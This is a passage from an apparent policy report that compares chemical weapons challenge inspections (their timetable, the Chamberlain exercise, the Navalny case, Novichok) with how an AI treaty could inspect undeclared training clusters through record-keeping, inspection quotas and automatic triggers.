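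Departing inspectors would pose a greater risk to confidentiality than they do at the OPCW. A former chemical inspector knows a little about many plants, but someone who had spent seven years inspecting one AI developer's clusters would know how that developer organised its work, and a competitor might pay millions for that knowledge. The OPCW's five-year secrecy agreement would cover most of the time the knowledge stayed useful, but it would be hard to enforce once the inspector had joined a company in another country. A ban on working for any developer for a year or two after leaving would be easier to enforce, but the inspectorate would have to pay former inspectors during that time, or few good engineers would take the job.

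## How a challenge inspection works, hour by hour

Resident inspectors can watch only the clusters a state has declared. For undeclared sites, the Convention provides for challenge inspections, which any member can request and the suspected state has no right to refuse. No member has ever requested one, so everything known about the procedure comes from the treaty text and rehearsals. The text sets a time limit for almost every step, so treaty drafters can work out how much a cheating state could hide before inspectors enter.

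### From the request to the gate

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, gives members the right to request a challenge inspection. The article encourages a member to ask the suspected state for an explanation first, which that state has ten days to provide, but the member may skip this step. The requesting state sends its request to the Executive Council and the Director-General at the same time. The request names the suspected state, the point of entry (usually an airport), the size and type of the site, the rule that may have been broken and the information behind the suspicion. The requesting state can withhold the site's location until shortly before the team travels.

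The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Stopping it requires the votes of three quarters of all members, or 31 of 41, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If both sit on the Council, the 31 votes must come from the other 39 members, so the inspection goes ahead if nine of them abstain or stay away. Preparations continue while the Council deliberates.

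Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets the timetable. The table gives the latest time for each step, in hours after the inspection team reaches the point of entry.

| Step | Undeclared site | Declared chemical plant |
|---|---|---|
| Host learns the location | At least 12 hours before arrival | At least 12 hours before arrival |
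| Host starts recording vehicles that leave | 12 | 12 |
| Host accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another | 24 | Not needed if the request stays within the declared boundary |
| Team reaches the perimeter and takes over watching the exits | 36 | 24 |
| Team enters the site | 108 | 27 |
| Inspection ends, unless the host agrees to extend it | 192 | 111 |

The host of an undeclared site may therefore have 120 hours (five days) between learning the location and giving inspectors access. The treaty allows much of this time for negotiating the perimeter, the boundary of the area to be inspected. If the host objects to the requested perimeter, it may propose a larger one that encloses it. The two sides can negotiate for 24 hours at the point of entry and another 72 at the site. If they still disagree, the host's perimeter becomes final, but the host must still give access to the area inside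 the original one.

Whether five days is too long depends on what the inspectors are looking for. The international lawyer Masahiko Asada, in a chapter of Thakur and Haru, cites experts who think five days is acceptable for chemicals, because detectors can find traces of a nerve agent in a reaction vessel even after extensive cleaning. Asada concludes that access to the right vessel matters more than the five days.

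### What the inspectors may see

The host receives 12 hours' notice of the inspectors' arrival in the country, and nobody has to record what leaves the site for the first 24 hours after that notice is given. The host then keeps the record until the inspectors reach the perimeter, but this record is worthless if the host is cheating. At the perimeter, the inspectors photograph and log the traffic, and may look inside departing lorries within limits agreed with the host. They may not search people, incoming vehicles or departing private cars. They may also take air, soil and waste-water samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter.

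Inside the site, managed access applies. The host must allow "the greatest degree of access", subject to its constitution, but may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or limit a chemical analysis to the presence or absence of listed substances. It can also ask the inspectors to choose a few rooms at random, or admit only one inspector to a sensitive area. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in another way, perhaps by lifting part of a cover or letting them look from a doorway.

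The requesting state may send an observer, who follows the inspection, advises the team and can contact that state's embassy throughout. The host may refuse the observer, but the final report must record the refusal. The inspectors cannot be nationals of either state.

The team sends a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to its base. The host sees a draft of the final report within 20 days and can ask the Secretariat to keep unrelated secrets out of it. The final report, due within 30 days, sets out the facts and assesses how far the host cooperated. The Council then considers whether the state broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If the accuser did abuse that right, it may have to pay some of the costs.

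### The Chamberlain exercise

In May 2002, 28 experts from eight countries met in Washington to work through a fictional inspection of a large chemical complex called Chamberlain. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) contains the script and a summary of their discussion. Chamberlain covered 700 acres and had about 50 buildings. The fictional inspection team had 30 members, compared with about ten in earlier rehearsals.

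The United States submits its request at 7.45 on a Monday morning. The Council lacks the votes to stop it, and the host learns the location at 4 a.m. on Tuesday. Commercial flights have too few seats, so four inspectors land on Tuesday afternoon and the other 26 arrive a day later on three planes. The host keeps the first four at the airport until everyone has arrived and officials have examined the equipment. The team reaches the plant at 2 a.m. on Thursday. Both sides have agreed on the perimeter by then, but the host uses the full 108 hours it is allowed, so the inspectors wait outside for three days. They enter at 5 a.m. on Sunday, 121 hours after the host learned the location.

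On Monday the team discovers that the host has told the workforce to stay at home. Officials present this as a courtesy that lets the inspectors move around more freely, but it leaves only the plant manager to interview, and the team loses time looking for keys. On Tuesday the host lets the inspectors into five of the 15 rooms in a research laboratory, chosen at random. All five are empty, and the inspectors cannot enter what looks like a high-security area down a corridor. A random choice of five rooms would miss illegal work confined to one room two times out of three. On Wednesday the host refuses to let the team sample some waste drums and offers treated waste water instead, which contains nothing suspicious. At the Council, the host's deputy foreign minister calls the inspection abusive and demands compensation.

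An American defence official wrote the script to provoke discussion, so it isn't evidence of how often such obstacles would arise. It is useful to a drafter because the host creates most of them without openly breaking a rule. For example, random selection works well for identical storage bunkers but poorly for a laboratory where each room has a different use. Several participants wanted the team to walk through the whole building with the doors open before choosing five rooms.

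The experts also found that 84 hours is less time than it sounds. With inspectors working in eight-hour shifts, only about ten of the 30 would be on duty at any time, and some of those would be guarding gates. The OPCW estimated that a team could collect and analyse at most seven samples on site. The team would need to take them in the first 36 hours to have results before leaving. Tucker reports that the OPCW had few interpreters who knew technical vocabulary and recruited no experts in forensic computing, the recovery of evidence from computers.

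The participants thought a challenge inspection was more likely to reveal a pattern of inconsistencies than filled munitions. They expected a guilty state to refuse entry to the building that held the munitions, because refusal would do it less political damage than proof.

### Lessons from the British trials

Britain began practising challenge inspections before the treaty was complete. A parliamentary question and answer, Cohen and Hamilton (1990), describes six at government sites over two years. The Ministry of Defence wanted to know whether it could demonstrate compliance and still protect its secrets. Britain gave the negotiators its results in *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990). The index in CBW Events' *United Kingdom and the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations* lists two further reports from 1991, on trials at civil chemical plants and on two joint exercises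 with Germany.

John Walker of the British Foreign Office summarised the lessons of the trials at the Washington workshop. The British concluded that inspectors can be given some form of access to any building, however sensitive, if the staff prepare carefully. They also found that a host should delay an answer rather than guess, and that paperwork kept for domestic regulators often helped to explain a site. Too much help from the host could make inspectors feel steered and become suspicious. Inspectors did better when they went straight to the areas of concern and followed the paper trail than when they planned their work around their instruments.

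One British rehearsal tested the observer's role. The person playing the observer arrived with a list of secrets to collect, and the hosts shut the observer in a small room for the whole inspection. The observer then called a press conference to accuse them of a cover-up. The hosts had reason to worry, since observers do not have the inspectors' duty of secrecy. But a host that confines the observer may lose the credibility it hoped to gain from the inspection.

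These were friendly exercises in which the hosts had no weapons to hide. They are good evidence that an honest state can convince inspectors that it is complying while still protecting its secrets, which is the issue that most worries AI developers, but much weaker evidence that inspectors would catch a dishonest state.

### The American exceptions

The United States accepted challenge inspections when it joined the Convention, then added conditions in domestic law. Title 22 of the U.S. Code requires the government to obtain a criminal search warrant for a challenge inspection if the site's owner withholds consent. The government must show a judge probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law, and the warrant must list the areas, documents and computers that the team may examine. A routine inspection requires only an administrative warrant, which a judge issues promptly once the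 government submits a suitable affidavit.

The Convention sets a lower standard than an American warrant requires, since a member needs only a concern to request an inspection. A member that withheld its best intelligence might therefore satisfy the OPCW without giving an American judge enough evidence to sign a warrant. The treaty allows for this by letting a host take account of its constitutional limits on searches. Other countries avoid the problem, as in Britain, where a minister can authorise the inspection under the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996*.

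American law also lets the president deny any inspection that may threaten national security. The Convention has no such exception, and Asada concludes that a president who used this power would put the United States in breach.

Another provision of the U.S. Code forbids sending samples to a laboratory outside the country. In the Chamberlain script, the team is ordered to take duplicates of any suspicious or ambiguous sample back to headquarters for checking. A team in the United States could not do this, so other governments would have to trust an analysis done there. The law also keeps inspectors away from research and personnel data unless the Convention requires access. An FBI agent must accompany nearly every team. Staff of the environmental and workplace-safety agencies are barred from joining, presumably so that companies need not fear fines for unrelated offences.

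These rules would do more damage if they were copied into a law on AI inspection. The equivalent of a chemical sample would be a copy of a computer log or a set of model weights, and a ban on exporting it would prevent analysis at a neutral site abroad. Research data would be the main evidence of what a cluster had trained.

### The same clock at a training cluster

Suppose chip sales and satellite images suggest that a state has trained a model above the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 undeclared chips, and a rival state requests an inspection under the Convention's timetable. The operator learns the location 12 hours before the inspectors land and may have another 108 hours before they enter the site.

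A model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second link could transfer in about 27 minutes. The operator could send out 27 copies before the inspectors reached the airport and 270 before they reached the machines. Watching lorries at the gate would not stop these transfers. An employee could also carry the model out on a drive, because inspectors may not search staff.

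Destroying evidence is even quicker. If the operator has encrypted its disks, it can make them unreadable by deleting the keys. It can also halt a training run, save the model's state, and have the chips answering customers' questions by the time the inspectors arrive. Under the faster assumption used earlier, an operator with 100,000 Nvidia B200 chips could start a run when the notice came and reach 10²⁶ FLOP about three hours after the deadline for letting inspectors in.

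The hardware is much harder to remove. At eight chips to a server and roughly 130 kilograms a server, 100,000 chips would weigh about 1,600 tonnes, or 80 loads for a 20-tonne lorry. Even if the operator cleared the halls in the 24 hours when nobody had to record the traffic, the power lines and cooling plant would remain. A small cluster would be easier to remove. A thousand B200s, which could reach the threshold in 1.4 years, might fit in one or two lorries.

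| Evidence | After 120 hours | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, cables and cooling plant | Still there at a large site | What the cluster could do, but not what it did |
| Electricity supplier's records | Outside the operator's control, though perhaps not the government's | Roughly how hard the cluster worked |
| Sales and customs records | Safe if the seller is abroad | How many chips the state should have |
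| Staff | Still alive to the facts, but the host can send them away | Whether a large run took place |
| Job logs, code and training data | Erasable within minutes or hours | What the chips computed |
| Saved copies of the model | Erasable, or already elsewhere | That a particular model exists |

The evidence most likely to survive shows only that the state had the means to break the rule. That is not enough to prove a breach of the reference rule, which forbids undeclared training runs but not undeclared clusters. If inspectors found 100,000 chips and no logs, the operator could say that it had been serving customers. If the treaty also required states to declare every cluster above a certain capacity, finding an undeclared one would be enough to prove a breach.

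A shorter timetable would not help much. The Convention's quicker schedule for declared plants would cut the warning from 120 hours to 39, which is still nearly 90 times as long as the operator needs to send the model out. Negotiators would do better to focus on what operators and others must record and keep.

### What preservation duties would change

The duty to keep records would have to apply all the time. If it began only with the notice of inspection, a cheat could erase the logs beforehand and claim that they had never existed. Operators above a certain size could keep job logs and power readings for several years and regularly deposit hashes of them with the inspectorate. The power records would take up little space. Kimpson and colleagues' method for detecting training from a building's power supply needs two readings a second, or 63 million a year, which fit in about 250 megabytes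 at four bytes each.

A secret cluster would not deposit any records, so the treaty would also have to bind the companies that supply it. Chipmakers could keep serial numbers and buyers' names, electricity companies could keep detailed meter readings, and network operators could record how much data each large connection carries. The network records could show, for example, that 2 terabytes left the site on the night the notice arrived, although they would not prevent someone from copying a model out. Supplier records are least reliable where the state owns the suppliers. In that case, the state would find a foreign chipmaker's sales records the hardest to alter.

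The treaty would need to treat missing records as a breach, or operators could erase them without penalty. Honest operators also lose data when equipment fails, so the rule would have to tolerate small gaps. The penalty for a large gap would have to be close to the penalty for an illegal run. Otherwise a guilty state would erase its records and accept the lesser penalty, just as the experts in Washington expected a state violating the chemical weapons ban to refuse inspectors entry.

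Managed access would need rewriting too. The Convention lets a host cover its computers and log them off, which in a data centre would hide nearly everything the inspectors came to see. Random selection suits rows of identical racks much better than it suited the Chamberlain laboratory, and one shift could easily check a few dozen chips chosen by serial number. Testing the operator's account of what the chips had done would be harder. If the operator produced logs of a ninety-day job, repeating a thousandth of it within 84 hours would take about 2,600 chips. The inspectors would have to borrow them from the host or finish the work elsewhere with sealed copies.

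The nationality rule would make it hard to staff the inspections that matter most, those between the United States and China. If either country challenged a site in the other, no American or Chinese inspector could take part, and those two countries have most of the people who know how to train a frontier model. An inspectorate would have to recruit and train experts from other countries, including specialists in forensic computing, well before the first request.

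The suspected cluster might also be in a third country. The Convention covers places under a member's control abroad, but if the host country has not joined, the member need only show that it took all necessary measures to get the inspectors in. AI developers routinely rent computing power abroad, whereas few armies would have kept chemical weapons on foreign soil. An AI treaty could close this gap by forbidding members' companies from training large models in countries that have not accepted inspection.

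## Why no state has ever requested a challenge inspection

*The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bertha, 2021) reports that no member had requested a challenge inspection by 2021. *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny*, an explainer from the independent Russian news outlet Meduza, reports that the procedure was still unused in early 2026. Accounts of the OPCW's conference that November describe accusations, denials and a lost election, but mention no request.

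### Accusations that led to no inspection

Around 2000, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the Convention, and Iran denied it. Cuba made a similar accusation about the American base at Guantanamo Bay. Neither the United States nor Cuba requested a challenge inspection. In January 2002 John Bolton, then the American under secretary of state for arms control, called challenge inspections "a flexible and indispensable tool" and rejected the view that requesting one was an abuse of power. Tucker reports that some officials and analysts already feared the procedure would lose its credibility if nobody used it soon.

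In August 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a Novichok nerve agent, and he survived. The following year, Britain and 44 other states questioned Russia under Article IX(2), which lets members seek clarification from each other directly. Meier and Kelle (2021) describe the request as British-led. Russia had ten days to reply (Quinn, 2021, *45 OPCW States Demand Answers About Navalny*).

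Sudan faced formal questions in 2025 over alleged chemical attacks in its civil war. The OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026) records that Mauritania, Chad and Benin sought clarification through the Council, that Sudan answered, and that the Council kept the matter on its agenda. Russia and Ukraine accuse each other of chemical attacks. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) lists three visits its experts made to Ukraine at Ukraine's request. Samples from the battlefield contained CS, a tear gas that the Convention forbids as a method of warfare. No member used those results to request a challenge inspection in Russia.

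### The second poisoning of Alexei Navalny

Navalny returned to Russia in 2021, went to prison, and died in an Arctic penal colony on 16 February 2024. The prison service attributed his death to natural causes. On 14 February 2026, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that laboratory tests had found a lethal toxin, epibatidine, in samples from his body, and accused Russia of killing him with it. In a joint statement published by the British foreign ministry (FCDO), the ministers added that they were worried Russia had not destroyed all its chemical weapons. The American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called the finding "troubling" and saw no reason to dispute it, according to FDD's *Russia's Alleged Use of Chemical Weapon To Murder Alexei Navalny* (2026), but the United States did not join the accusation.

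Epibatidine comes from a South American frog. Chemists have been able to make it since the 1990s, when they hoped to turn it into a painkiller but gave up because the useful dose was too close to the fatal one. It is more toxic than the nerve agent VX, but it appears on none of the Convention's schedules.

Russia denied the accusation and argued that the OPCW should not be discussing it. Meduza's *Russia formally rejects Navalny poisoning allegations* reports that Vladimir Tarabrin, Russia's representative to the OPCW, said toxins such as epibatidine fall under the Biological Weapons Convention. This argument was convenient for Russia because an accuser under that treaty can only complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

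The Director-General rejected the argument on 2 March. The general purpose criterion applies whether a poison was extracted from a frog or synthesized in a laboratory. The same poison can fall under both the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Ricin and saxitoxin, which living organisms produce, have long been in Schedule 1 of the latter.

The five governments' first letter to the OPCW did not invoke any procedure. The lawyer Barry de Vries explains in the Lieber Institute's *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* (2026) that they could have sought a challenge inspection or an investigation of alleged use. An investigation did not suit the case well because it normally starts with a request from a state that considers itself the victim, and Navalny was a Russian who died in Russia. On 5 March the governments instead requested clarification under Article IX(4),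 which sends questions through the Executive Council. The Council's chairman forwarded the request to Russia the same day.

Korczynski (2026), in *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski, Deputy Permanent Representative of Germany*, told the Council that Russia had developed a second undeclared chemical weapons programme in addition to Novichok. The drafters had created challenge inspections for this kind of suspicion, but Germany asked only for answers. So did Britain, which said in its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* that Russia must respond comprehensively.

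Marc-Michael Blum, a former OPCW official, told Meduza that an inspection would probably achieve little. He thought someone had most likely made the epibatidine in an ordinary chemical laboratory and could easily remove the traces before inspectors arrived. His argument is convincing about physical traces, since a poisoner needs very little of such a toxic substance, but less so about people and records. In July the European Union sanctioned six Russian military scientists, and Adnkronos' *Russia, EU sanctions six individuals involved in Navalny poisoning* (2026) reports that some of them had published articles on making epibatidine while working at a research centre called Signal. Inspectors could have asked to see the centre's records and interview those scientists, but Russia could have described the work as medical or protective research, which the Convention permits.

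The OPCW's *Circulation of the Response by the Russian Federation* (2026) shows that Russia answered the clarification request on 13 March, two days before its deadline. The reply did not resolve the matter, and the Council kept it on its agenda. France wrote again on 4 May, sixty days after the request, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). At sixty days, the Convention allows a dissatisfied member to call for a special session of all the members. A member can ask for a group of experts before then. The Moscow Times (2021) described both options during the first Navalny dispute. The five governments do not appear to have used either in 2026.

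In July Tarabrin told the Council that Russia gave all its clarifications on time and "in the same style" as the questions. He complained that the other side wanted an admission of guilt and offered no evidence, according to RIA Novosti's *Постпред при ОЗХО опроверг утверждения о неготовности России сотрудничать* (2026). On 24 November Russia failed for the fourth time in a row to win a Council seat, receiving 46 votes and losing to Poland and Estonia (UNN's *росія вчетверте поспіль не потрапила до Виконавчої ради ОЗХЗ* (2026)). The next day Tarabrin's deputy said that Russia's accusers had not produced even a plausible explanation for any of the alleged incidents (Lenta.ru's *Россия ответила на обвинения в применении химоружия* (2026)).

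### How well the usual explanations fit

Governments have publicly accused Iran, Sudan and Russia of cheating, so at least the accusers did not think the threat of a challenge inspection had deterred them. Successful deterrence therefore seems unlikely to explain why no state has ever requested one. The threat may still discourage states from building large secret factories, which are hard to clean, and push them towards small laboratories. That would fit the Navalny case, but the effect is hard to confirm because nobody can observe the factories that states decided not to build.

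Fear of exposing intelligence sources fits the Iranian case better. Iran could have used the details in a request to identify the sources. Tucker lists this among the considerations affecting any American request. It may also have mattered in 2026. Meduza suggests that the five governments avoided using the biological treaty partly because a complaint to the Security Council would have given Russia all their evidence. But they had already announced their main finding, so this fear can explain only why they withheld the rest, such as how they obtained the samples or what they knew about the laboratory.

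Retaliation is a real possibility, and Russia has already retaliated on a small scale. In October 2021, within days of the questions from Britain and its partners, it sent its own questions to Britain, Germany, France and Sweden. It then assessed their answers in *Note Verbale No. 54 from the Permanent Representation of the Russian Federation* (2021). A challenge inspection in Russia could have led to one at a British or German defence laboratory. That would have been a nuisance, though Britain's own trials had shown that a prepared host can protect its secrets. Retaliation explains much less about the Sudan case, where Benin and Mauritania also stopped at asking questions, although they have no large defence laboratories to protect.

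An inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser and help the accused. Suppose a government is 90 per cent sure that a state is cheating, and that inspectors would find proof at a guilty site one time in five. The chance of finding proof is only 18 per cent. If *G* is the accuser's gain from finding proof and *L* is its loss from an empty inspection, a request makes sense only if 0.18*G* is greater than 0.82*L*, so the gain must be more than four and a half times the loss. The accused would call an empty result an acquittal, even though it would lower the probability of guilt only from 90 to 88 per cent.

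This explanation fits the Navalny case best, given Blum's doubts, and it becomes stronger with time. Bertha argues that the longer challenge inspections go unused, the more attention the first will attract and the more people will expect of it. A government with good evidence might have requested an inspection in 1999, but would now want overwhelming evidence, and with that it might not need inspectors.

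Easier alternatives to a challenge inspection explain most of what governments have done since 2013. They have used clarification requests, expert visits at the host's invitation, sanctions, and in Syria special missions outside the Convention's own procedures, most of which require little from the accuser. These alternatives do not explain the Iranian case, in which the United States accused Iran publicly but took the matter no further. They also work badly when the evidence is in the suspected state. Ukraine can invite experts to collect samples from its own trenches but not to visit a Russian laboratory. In July 2025, Russia asked the OPCW for a technical visit of its own. Fourteen months later, RIA Novosti's *Россия продолжает диалог с ОЗХО по визиту экспертов, заявил постпред* (2026) reported that the two sides were still discussing an expert visit, apparently the same one. The timetable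 for a challenge inspection would have put inspectors inside a site within five days of their arrival.

Powerful allies are less able to block a challenge inspection at the start than many people assume, because stopping one takes 31 of the Council's 41 votes. *Более трети мест в совете ОЗХО заняли страны с единым политическим интересом* (Telyashev, 2026) reports that after the November election, Russia's Tarabrin complained that a single political bloc held more than a third of the seats, which means at least 14. If that whole bloc refused to stop an inspection in Russia, Russia's allies could gather at most 27 votes, four short of the number needed.

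An accused state's allies matter more after the inspectors have reported. The Executive Council needs 28 votes to find a violation, so 14 members can prevent a finding by abstaining, and Russia can veto any binding measure in the Security Council. A government that expects this has little reason to accept the political consequences of requesting an inspection. This explanation is persuasive for Russia but less so for Iran or Sudan, which have no veto.

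Most of these burdens fall on the state that makes the request, while all 193 members would benefit from exposing a violator, so each member can reasonably hope that another will go first. The five governments shared the burden of a clarification request in 2026, and nothing in the treaty prevents a group from doing the same for an inspection. They still chose to ask questions, which suggests that they also doubted the benefit of an inspection.

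### Short-notice inspections that states do request

Other agreements show that governments will use short-notice inspections when a request does not amount to an accusation.

| Inspection | Who can start it | Yearly limit | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention, challenge inspection | Any member, unless 31 of 41 Council members object | None | Never requested |
| Vienna Document, inspection of a chosen area | Any participating state | Three per host, one of them from any one state | Dozens in a typical year before 2022 |
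| New START, short-notice visit to a declared nuclear base | The United States or Russia | 18 each | 328 in total, none after early 2020 |
| International Atomic Energy Agency, special inspection | The agency | None | Romania invited one in 1992; North Korea refused one in 1993 |
| Nuclear test ban treaty of 1996, on-site inspection | 30 of 51 Executive Council members | None | Treaty not in force |

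The Vienna Document is an agreement on military openness among the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. It lets a state send four inspectors to an area it chooses in another state's territory, with as little as 36 hours' notice. The inspectors have 48 hours to look for troops or exercises that the host should have reported. The host cannot refuse the visit, though it may close sensitive points. American inspectors made the first such visit in 1987, under an earlier agreement, to a Soviet exercise near Minsk. The visits have since become so routine that a state making one rarely means to imply a violation.

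These inspections are much less intrusive than a search of a chemical plant or data centre, because troops and tanks are large and inspectors mostly need to count them. Once other states have used up a host's annual quota of three visits, the host can go the rest of the year without inspections, and a friendly government could deliberately use up one of the three visits. The visits did not stop Russia from massing troops around Ukraine before its 2022 invasion. They are good evidence that a quota makes requests routine, but much weaker evidence that inspections restrain a government set on war.

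North Korea is the best-known case in which an international body made the accusation itself. In 1992 North Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency that it had separated plutonium once, producing about 90 grams. The agency's samples indicated that the country had done so several times. American satellite images showed two undeclared sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that seemed to hold waste from the separation. In February 1993 the agency's director, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the agency's board found North Korea in breach of its obligations and reported it to the Security Council.

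The IAEA's inspectors never saw the two sites. North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in June 1993, a 1994 agreement with the United States postponed the question of access, and in 2006 North Korea tested a nuclear weapon. But the request turned a technical discrepancy into a formal finding in less than two months. The IAEA could act because it had its own laboratory results and did not need a member to accuse anyone. The OPCW's staff lack that power. On Sudan, the Director-General told the Council that the Secretariat "has no authority to act on its own initiative".

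### Who should be able to start an AI inspection

Delays like those in the Navalny case would be hard to accept in an AI treaty. At the faster rate used earlier, 10,000 B200 chips could reach the threshold in 51 days, so a state could complete an undeclared run in the 60 days between the clarification request of 5 March and the French follow-up of 4 May. Clarification requests would still help resolve honest mistakes, but a state that suspected a training run was in progress would need a procedure it was willing to use immediately.

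Negotiators could let the inspecting organisation request inspections, as in the North Korean case. This would protect individual governments from retaliation and give the organisation's measurements some weight. But its director would have to accuse the United States or China, which would probably provide much of the organisation's money and help choose the director's successor. The nuclear agency has not requested a special inspection of an unwilling state since 1993. The organisation should have this power, but a treaty that relied only on its willingness to use it could end up with another unused procedure.

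An accuser is far better off if the council must vote to stop an inspection than if it must vote to start one. If two thirds of a council the size of the OPCW's had to approve each inspection, the accused could prevent one by persuading 14 members to abstain. The bloc that Tarabrin complained about could then block inspections of any of its members on its own. In a treaty between only the United States and China, requiring a vote to start would give each country a veto over inspections of itself, so each would need the right to inspect the other without a vote.

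### Making requests ordinary with a quota

If the United States and China could each make twelve short-notice visits a year to buildings of their choice in the other's territory, without giving reasons, most of the risks that discourage challenge inspections would shrink. A visit would not prompt retaliation, because the other side would be using its own quota anyway. Finding nothing would be normal and would embarrass nobody. Intelligence would also be safer, because if nine of the twelve visits went to buildings chosen at random and three to buildings named by an informant, the host could not tell which were which.

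An inspection quota is only useful if the inspecting state knows roughly where to look. If electricity records and satellite images narrowed the search to 60 buildings that could hold a large cluster, twelve random visits in a year would have a 20 per cent chance of including the right one. If better intelligence reduced the list to 15, the chance would be 80 per cent. Governments would therefore still depend on their own spies and satellites, but the quota would let them act on a suspicion too weak to justify an accusation.

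Negotiators would have to deal with the weakness of the Vienna Document, which is that a yearly inspection quota can run out. A host that had received its twelfth and last visit by August could start a hidden training run in September and finish before New Year. The simplest remedy is to keep a separate challenge procedure, with no yearly limit, for use after that. In a treaty with many members, each major rival would also need a reserved share of the quota, or a host's allies could use up the visits on buildings they knew had no hidden training.

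Companies might be the main opponents of unannounced visits. Inspectors would make twelve a year to data centres whose owners had done nothing suspicious, and each visit would carry some risk of exposing the owners' secrets. Negotiators could reduce the burden by dividing a visit into stages. Inspectors would first check whether the building held a large number of linked AI chips, and would leave if it did not. They would look at power records and job logs only if they found an undeclared cluster.

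### Automatic triggers

Andersson Sundén and colleagues want inspections that don't depend on one state accusing another. At a two-day research event in April 2026, they studied an Uppsala University database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. In bilateral treaties, 95 per cent of the mechanisms relied on the parties' own inspectors. In multilateral treaties, 47 per cent used inspectors from an international body, who relied on remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as national inspectors did. All ten clauses forbidding interference with satellites and similar national surveillance, and all seven bans on concealment, were in bilateral treaties.

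They therefore recommend a new organisation for a multilateral AI treaty. It would monitor continuously, using a worldwide network that collects data on electricity, chip exports and cloud use, along with any readings operators volunteer. An unexplained sign of large-scale computation would automatically trigger an inspection, replacing challenges that depend on a government's accusation.

One explanation is that formal challenges go unused when the violator has a great power as its patron. The data on challenge inspections behind this claim have not yet been published, and the Convention's record only partly supports it, since members also declined to challenge states without a veto. The case for automatic triggers does not depend on this explanation. A trigger would also reduce the risks of retaliation, exposed sources and embarrassment if inspectors found nothing, because no government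 would have made the request. The percentages show what negotiators wrote into treaties, not which mechanisms caught violators.

False alarms are the most obvious objection. Suppose the network watches 1,000 large users of electricity and wrongly flags each one in 1 per cent of months. That would produce 120 false alarms a year. If there were one hidden cluster, and the network had a 90 per cent chance of finding it, fewer than one alarm in 130 would be real. If inspectors followed up every alarm, they would be exhausted, and governments would soon tire of admitting them.

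Requiring two different signals would greatly reduce false alarms. If an inspection required both an odd pattern of electricity use and unexplained chip purchases, each with the same error rates and independent of the other, there would be about 1.2 false alarms a year, and 40 per cent of alarms would be real. The chance of finding the hidden cluster would fall only from 90 to 81 per cent. In practice the signals would not be fully independent, because an ordinary company opening a new data centre buys chips and electricity at the same time. A short question to the operator could clear up many of these cases, provided the operator was already required to preserve its records.

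States could also manipulate the triggers. If the treaty published the exact threshold for an alarm, a cheat would stay just below it. If the organisation kept the threshold secret, members could suspect it of choosing a number that favoured some states. It could publish the kinds of data it used and deposit a hash of the exact threshold, which would let members confirm later that nobody had changed it to catch a particular state. A rival could still set off false alarms, for example by buying chips through a shell company in the target's territory, and a state that owned its electricity company could still supply false readings. The organisation would have to give more weight to evidence the suspected state did not control, such as foreign sales records and satellite images of cooling equipment.

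Consent is the hardest problem, because an automatic rule can trigger a request for an inspection but cannot make a government admit inspectors. A government could refuse, as North Korea did in 1993, so the treaty would have to make refusal a breach and penalize it without a further vote. Legislatures may be reluctant to admit foreign inspectors on the basis of a formula when no minister or ally has judged the suspicion serious. If Congress copied its warrant rules for chemical inspections, an American judge might also decide that two unexplained readings are not probable cause.

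## Novichok: an agent the lists did not name

Automatic triggers and lists cover only what their designers included. For 23 years the Convention's schedules left out the Novichoks, a class of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. Members added them only after an attack in England in 2018. Within eleven weeks of the change taking effect, someone used a related agent that the new entries did not cover.

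### The programme Russia did not declare

Lord Hughes, a former UK Supreme Court judge, led the British public inquiry into the 2018 attack. His *Report into the death of Dawn Sturgess* (Hughes, 2025) traces the Novichok agents to Foliant, a secret programme that a state research institute in Moscow ran from the 1970s. Vil Mirzayanov, an analytical chemist, had worked at the institute since 1965 and ended his career there as head of the department for countering foreign technical spying. In 1992, as negotiators were completing the Convention, he told the press that the work had not stopped. The Russian authorities arrested him but later dropped the case. Two other scientists, Vladimir Uglev and Lev Fyodorov, also spoke out.

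Western governments knew about the agents by the 1990s but did not ask to add them to the schedules. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020), in *Updating the CWC*, give two reasons. A request might have exposed intelligence sources, and publicity might have encouraged other countries to make the agents. Mirzayanov did not publish their structures until his 2008 memoir.

Russia joined the Convention in November 1997 and had to declare every chemical weapon it possessed, listed or not. Its declaration did not mention Novichoks. Hughes writes that he is "sure" the declaration was incomplete and that Russia had the agents from 1997 until at least 2018. He uses "sure" only for facts proved to the standard of a criminal court. His evidence includes the scientists' accounts and a letter in which Britain's national security adviser said that Russia was still making and storing small quantities in the 2000s.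 He also relies on secret evidence, which outsiders cannot test.

Russia might have argued that it kept small amounts for permitted protective research. Instead, it has always denied researching or producing them.

### Salisbury and Amesbury

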